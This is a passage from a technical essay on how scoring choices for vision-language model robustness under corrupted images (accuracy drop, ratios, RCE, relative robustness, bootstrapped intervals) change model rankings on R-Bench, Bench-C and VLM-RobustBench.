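The gains occur only on reasoning questions and only for the two LLaVA models. These models scored low on clean MathVista images (23.3% and 26.5%, compared with Qwen's 61.6%), so their scores had less room to fall. All three models lost accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image.

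Xing and colleagues report no error bars in their tables. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so LLaVA-1.5's gain of 1.08 points is about 11 questions. In a single comparison, a gain that size exceeds two standard errors only if no more than about 30 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That is 3% of answers, about the rate Saxena and colleagues found on MMBench at their mildest severity, with much stronger models. LLaVA-1.5 gained under all five corruptions, but all five gains are measured against the same clean score, so they are not independent.

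LLaVA-1.6's gain of 0.35 points on ScienceQA is even weaker evidence. The percentages are consistent with a set of 2,017 questions, so the gain is seven questions. Taken alone, a gain of that size would be within the noise if more than about 12 answers had changed.

LLaVA-1.6's rise on MathVista under fog, from 26.5% to 30.7%, is harder to dismiss as noise. It gained 42 questions, or about four standard errors if a tenth of the answers changed. But this is the largest gain among dozens of comparisons, and the fog results need checking. Two other models, Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, have the same scores under fog as on clean images in every column, including the sub-scores, which suggests that someone copied the clean results or that the program never added the fog.

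LLaVA-1.5's clean score on the cognition part of MME, a test of perception and reasoning, also differs between tables, at 357.85 in one and 316.43 in another. This gap of about 41 points gives a sense of the noise, and it is larger than the 35-point range of the model's scores on the five sets of corrupted images (326 to 361).

Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can help a model focus on the relevant parts of an image. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention over ScienceQA images generally became more concentrated as corruption increased. But the model's average score on those questions fell slightly, so more concentrated attention did not lead to more right answers. Particular corruptions could still produce a real gain for particular models, but showing this would require counting how many answers changed and repeating the test on new questions.

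### Why ratios are noisier

Ratios such as RCE divide the drop by the visual gain, so a small gain magnifies both the drop and its error. After this division, the drop's standard error at high severity is about 2 percentage points of RCE on MMBench and about 13 on MMMU-Pro.

The visual gain is also an estimate. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, with a standard error of 1.4 points at best, if every question it answered correctly without the image was also answered correctly with it. The standard error would be 3.5 points if the answers with and without the image were unrelated. Even with the smaller error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10 points, so the same 2-point drop could mean an RCE of 50% or 20%.

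The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is less noisy than a ratio that divides by visual gain, because clean accuracy is usually much larger, but noise can still make comparisons uncertain. A's ratio is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.05, and B's is 0.93, with a standard error of about 0.06. The gap of 0.13 is only 1.8 standard errors, while the gap between their accuracy drops is 2.5. With these 100 questions, the evidence that B lost fewer points is stronger than the evidence that B kept a larger share of its accuracy.

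### Bootstrapping over questions

Working out a separate formula for every metric is tedious, and bootstrapping avoids it. A program does the following:

1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the metric on the drawn questions.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

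When the program draws a question, it must keep all the answers to that question together (clean, corrupted at every severity, and without the image), because they are related. If several questions share a photograph, the program should draw photographs instead. To compare two models, it should draw the same questions for both and record the difference in their scores each time, to account for questions that are hard for both.

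The method also works for judge scores between 0 and 1, where an answer can lose part of a point and the formula with b and c doesn't apply. For RCE, the visual gain may be near zero or negative in some draws, which makes the ratio very large or negative. When this happens often, the tester should report the drop and the visual gain with separate intervals and leave out the ratio.

Bootstrapping measures only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of questions. It assumes a judge's verdicts are correct and doesn't correct for how the questions were chosen. A narrow interval on Bench-C means the estimate is precise for questions on which three small models gave unstable answers. Resampling those 849 questions adds no information about the 3,151 that Sui and colleagues left out.

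## How scoring choices change which models look robust

Researchers can calculate several robustness scores from the same answers, and each score may rank the models differently. R-Bench, Bench-C and VLM-RobustBench report enough results to measure how much the ranking changes. The measure here is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

With few models, chance can produce large correlations. Two unrelated rankings of nine models have a correlation above 0.70 or below −0.70 about one time in 20. The equivalent cutoffs are about ±0.56 for 13 models and ±0.45 for 20.

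### Corrupted accuracy and relative robustness in R-Bench

Li and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are now mainly useful as an example of how rankings depend on the scoring method. They scored each model by its accuracy on corrupted images and by relative robustness, which multiplies the score of the model's answer on the clean image by that answer's agreement with its answer on the corrupted image. The table shows seven of the models, with ranks in brackets.

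| Model | Corrupted accuracy | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 (1) | 0.491 (1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.572 (2) | 0.430 (4) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 (3) | 0.422 (6) |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 0.564 (4) | 0.440 (2) |
| MiniCPM | 0.541 (8) | 0.368 (17) |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.531 (11) | 0.436 (3) |
| VisualGLM | 0.420 (20) | 0.260 (20) |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81 over all 20 models. GPT-4o is first and VisualGLM last in both, but mPLUG-Owl3 rises eight places and MiniCPM falls nine.

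The multiple-choice results help explain why. The published percentages imply that mPLUG-Owl3 answered 318 of the 495 corrupted questions correctly and MiniCPM 316. Of the questions each model got right, mPLUG-Owl3 also answered 288 correctly on the clean image, and MiniCPM 247. The remaining correct answers, 30 for mPLUG-Owl3 and 69 for MiniCPM, were to questions the model got wrong on the clean image. Relative robustness leaves out these answers, which corrupted accuracy counts.

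Corruption is unlikely to have helped MiniCPM see 69 images better. The model's answers may have varied from run to run, or the scoring procedure may have misinterpreted some of its replies to the clean images. If the scoring was at fault, MiniCPM's 17th place is partly a measurement error.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. MiniCPM and mPLUG-Owl3 are only 0.010 apart in corrupted accuracy but 0.068 apart in relative robustness. The models in 7th to 10th place in corrupted accuracy are within about 0.006 of each other. R-Bench's final ranking averages the two scores, which puts mPLUG-Owl3 sixth and MiniCPM twelfth.

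### Rankings by answer format

The order changes much more between answer formats. At low corruption strength, Qwen2-VL ties for second place in relative robustness on multiple choice but comes 17th on short answers. The table shows ranks averaged over all three strengths. (Averaging also avoids a likely error in the published results, where the low-strength and middle-strength multiple-choice scores seem to have swapped places for a few models.)

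| Model | Multiple choice | Short answers | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Gemini Flash | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Monkey | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19 | 7 | 16 |

These are the rank correlations between formats for all 20 models:

| Formats compared | Corrupted accuracy | Relative robustness |
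|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and short answers | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice and descriptions | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Short answers and descriptions | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Only the 0.62 is clearly higher than chance would produce. A tester who ranked these models by relative robustness on multiple choice would learn nothing about their ranking on descriptions.

The formats use different questions, which could explain some of the disagreement between them. But R-Bench also seems to use different questions at each corruption strength, and its relative-robustness rankings at low and high strength still correlate at 0.89 for multiple choice, 0.92 for short answers and 0.83 for descriptions. A new sample of questions in the same format therefore makes little difference to the rankings.

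Two explanations remain. The short-answer questions may test different skills from the multiple-choice ones, or the judge may consistently favour some models' writing styles. Either would make rankings stable within a format but different between formats. Telling them apart would require asking the same questions in every format.

Scoring choices affect one of the paper's conclusions. Li and colleagues report that open models have better relative robustness than closed ones, and advise companies with closed models to work on consistency. But three of the top four models on multiple choice are closed. The closed models rank 8th, 14th, 18th and 19th on descriptions, which lowers their overall scores. Part of this disadvantage may come from varying the details they mention.

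### Five rankings of the Bench-C models

Sui and colleagues publish clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy, drop, ratio and agreement for 13 models on the same multiple-choice questions, so differences between the five rankings come only from the metric. The table shows six of the models, with ranks among all 13 in brackets. The last column shows how much of its margin over guessing each model keeps on corrupted images, as a share, assuming that guessing scores 25%.

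| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Ratio | Agreement | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% (1) | 11.5 (13) | 0.83 (13) | 75.3% (9) | 72% (7) |
| SAIL-VL | 58.0% | 51.7% (3) | 6.3 (6) | 0.89 (3) | 75.7% (7) | 81% (1) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 59.4% | 50.4% (5) | 8.9 (9) | 0.85 (8) | 79.8% (2) | 74% (6) |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 41.6% (8) | 4.9 (3) | 0.89 (2) | 80.0% (1) | 77% (4) |
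| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 40.0% (9) | 4.0 (1) | 0.91 (1) | 73.7% (12) | 79% (2) |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 31.1% (13) | 4.1 (2) | 0.88 (4) | 79.6% (3) | 60% (13) |

Qwen2.5-VL ranks first by corrupted accuracy but last by drop and ratio. Across the 13 models, corrupted accuracy and drop have a rank correlation of −0.77, so switching between them nearly reverses the order. The correlation between corrupted accuracy and ratio is −0.48.

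Agreement is almost unrelated to both corrupted accuracy (0.15) and drop (0.02). Falcon2 has the smallest drop but changes its answer on more than a quarter of the corrupted images, the second-highest share of the 13 models. Its accuracy hardly falls because many of the changes either correct a wrong answer, which offsets losses elsewhere, or replace one wrong answer with another.

The last column shows how much of the ratio's preference for weak models comes from guessing. Emu3-Chat beats guessing by 10.2 points on clean images and loses 4.1 of them, or 40%, on corrupted ones. Qwen2.5-VL loses 11.5 of its 41.7 points, or 28%. Subtracting the guesses changes the ratio's correlation with corrupted accuracy from −0.48 to 0.59. Bench-C draws its questions from six benchmarks, which may not all have four options. If guessing gives 20% rather than 25%, the correlation is 0.41, and SAIL-VL and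 Falcon2 still rank in the top two.

Some comparisons come out the same whether models are scored by accuracy on corrupted images or by drop in accuracy. For example, SAIL-VL does better than DeepSeek-VL2 on both. Eight of the 13 models are worse on both measures than at least one other model. The other five (Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL, SAIL-VL, mPLUG-Owl3 and Falcon2) can each be a reasonable choice, depending on how much a smaller drop matters to the user. Listing these five is more informative than a single ranking and doesn't require weighting the two measures.

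Models that are more accurate on clean images don't always lose more, either. Sui and colleagues also tested two commercial models on 100 questions each. GPT-4o was right on 68.0% of the clean images and lost 7.6 points, and Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 67.9% and lost 8.4. Both started slightly above Qwen2.5-VL and lost less. But these samples are much smaller than the 849 questions in the main test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

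### Corruption error and visual gain in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues rank nine models by two scores. Mean corruption error divides each model's errors by those of a reference model. Relative Corruption Error (RCE) divides the drop by visual gain. The table shows the ranks from their preprint.

| Model | MMBench, corruption error | MMBench, RCE | MMMU-Pro, corruption error | MMMU-Pro, RCE |
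|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4 | 3 | 7 (tied) | 2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 5 | 5 | 7 (tied) | 4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Corruption error and RCE largely agree on MMBench, with a correlation of 0.87. On MMMU-Pro the correlation is −0.18, which is too weak to show a relationship across nine models. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks sixth on MMMU-Pro by corruption error and first by RCE, although it leads by no more than a couple of questions.

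Rankings also depend on the question set. Qwen3-VL-30B ranks first by RCE on MMBench but seventh on MMMU-Pro. The correlation between the two question sets is 0.55 for the RCE rankings and 0.18 for the corruption-error rankings. With nine models, either correlation could arise by chance.

Saxena and colleagues' results don't support their claim that InternVL3.5 models show better RCE but higher corruption error, which they attribute to the models' high visual gain and moderate clean accuracy. On MMBench, the InternVL models rank sixth, eighth and ninth by RCE, behind all the Qwen and Molmo models. Of the three, only the 14B model ranks higher by RCE than by corruption error, and only by one place. On MMMU-Pro, the three models rank first, third and fourth by corruption error but fifth, eighth and sixth by RCE, which is the opposite of the pattern they describe.

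Dividing by visual gain also changes the order of the models very little. Multiplying each model's RCE by its visual gain gives its average drop, and on MMMU-Pro, ranking by average drop gives the same order as ranking by RCE. On MMBench, only one pair changes places. Molmo2-4B lost about 2.4 points and Qwen3-VL-8B about 2.5, but Molmo2-4B has the worse RCE because images added 43.6 points to its accuracy, compared with 48.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

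A model that hardly uses the image can still get a good RCE. RCE divides the drop under corruption by the visual gain, so a small gain should penalise the model, but such a model may have no drop, and its RCE is then zero. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has the smallest visual gain (7.1 points) and the best RCE, and Molmo2-8B has the second-smallest gain (7.4 points) and the second-best RCE. Leaving out models that gain little from the image would avoid this problem.

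### Why weaker models can have smaller drops

Scoring robustness by the drop in accuracy tends to favor weaker models, because they have fewer correct answers to lose and corruption can't take away the ones they got by guessing. Accuracy on corrupted images tends to favor stronger models, since a model that is far ahead on clean images usually stays ahead even after losing more accuracy.

Different versions of one model show the same effect. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. They also tested the "thinking" version, which Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering.

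| Version | Clean accuracy | Average corrupted accuracy | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.2% | 34.7% | 0.5 points |
| Step-by-step prompt | 42.0% | 38.9% | 3.1 points |
| Thinking version | 50.0% | 46.2% | 3.8 points |

The thinking version answers about 11 more questions in every 100 correctly than the direct version when the images are corrupted. But its average drop is about seven times as large, and its worst drop is 23.1 points compared with 9.0, so a developer who tracked only the drop would conclude that reasoning had made the model fragile.

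The thinking version's larger drop suggests that some of the answers it gains by reasoning depend on visual details that corruption removes, so better images would help it more than the direct version.

### The exchange rate inside a combined score

Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, designed several robustness metrics that testers can combine into one score and adapt to different uses. Any combined score sets an exchange rate between its parts, and the exchange rate can decide the winner. A simple example is:

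score = corrupted accuracy − λ × drop

Here λ is how many points of corrupted accuracy one point of drop is worth. On Bench-C, Qwen2.5-VL scores best when λ is below about 0.7, SAIL-VL when it is between about 0.7 and 5, and Falcon2 when it is higher. Publishing only the combined score hides the choice of λ, so testers need to publish the weights and the separate scores with it.

A model can also score better under the formula by being worse on clean images. Suppose two models are right on 50% of corrupted images, but one is right on 70% of clean images and the other on 55%. For any λ above 0, the second model gets the better score. Nobody choosing a model to use would want that, so the drop in accuracy shouldn't count in that choice once the tester knows the corrupted accuracy.

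### The comparisons that are missing

No published study appears to have scored free-text answers about the same corrupted images with both string matching and a judge, and also asked the same questions as multiple choice. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.09 between string matching and a judge, but they measured accuracy on clean images, not how much it drops when images are corrupted.

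Such a study would also need a baseline for how consistently a single metric ranks the models. A tester could split the questions into two random halves and rank the models on each half with the same metric. If those two rankings have a correlation of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the string-matching and judge rankings would be weak evidence that the scoring method matters. If the baseline is 0.95, the same 0.5 would be strong evidence. Drops in accuracy are noisier than accuracies, so their baseline will probably be lower.

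R-Bench doesn't list clean accuracy in its results tables, so nobody can calculate drops from them or repeat the Bench-C comparison for free text. Publishing the raw answers would solve this and let others rescore them with new judges.

There is little research on newer models. The conference version of VLM-RobustBench, also by Saxena and colleagues, adds GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model. Qiu and colleagues tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have been tested more narrowly. Rehman and Shafique used multiple choice, and Jung and colleagues measured changes in the final answer.

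None of these studies compares scoring methods for free-text answers from a current flagship model, and such a comparison may not exist yet. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, a benchmark for reading and reasoning about text in images, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) say that the robustness of multimodal models under controlled degradation is still not well enough understood.

### Which metric fits which decision

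Saxena and colleagues recommend worst-case drop and severe-failure rate to judge the risk of using a model, mean corruption error to rank models, and RCE to account for answers that don't need the image. Worst-case drop suits risk assessment, but mean corruption error ranked their models mostly by clean accuracy, and RCE ranked them almost exactly as average drop did. The table has more specific suggestions for which score to use for each purpose.

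| Decision | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Expected accuracy on the images it will receive | Clean and corrupted accuracy separately |
| Deciding whether to buy a better camera | Accuracy drop of the chosen model | Drop for each corruption the camera causes |
| Comparing two versions of a model | Questions that only one version gets right on the same corrupted images | Clean accuracy of both versions |
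| Finding failures | Right-wrong pairs for each corruption | Worst-case drop |
| Checking whether a model uses the image | Visual gain | RCE, if visual gain is large |
| Monitoring images without reference answers | Agreement, minus the disagreement between repeated runs | A sample of answers marked by hand |

To choose a model, the tester needs an estimate of m, the share of images that will be corrupted:

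expected accuracy = (1 − m) × clean accuracy + m × corrupted accuracy

On Bench-C, Phi-4 scores 60.4% on clean images and 50.6% on corrupted ones, while SAIL-VL scores 58.0% and 51.7%. SAIL-VL therefore has the higher expected accuracy only if more than about 70% of the images are corrupted. Qwen2.5-VL beats both whatever the share of corrupted images, even though it has the largest drop of all 13 models. A calculation for actual use should be based on questions like those the model will receive.

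When comparing versions, the tester should score the old and new answers with the same judge, since an updated judge can shift every score. Then they can count the corrupted images that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and the reverse. If the new version fixes 60 answers and breaks 20, it is better overall, but the 20 may include something users rely on, and neither the drop nor the average corrupted accuracy would reveal them.

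Sorting the right-wrong pairs by corruption is a better way to find failures than starting with averages. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B ranks third of nine models by average RCE but last by worst-case drop, and the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.33. Reading a few dozen answers from the worst corruption would then help show whether the model misread the image or the scoring rule rejected a correct reply.

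For a product that gives open answers, the tester should use open questions for all of these decisions, even though multiple choice is easier to score. In R-Bench, Qwen2-VL ranked third in relative robustness on multiple choice but 18th on short answers.
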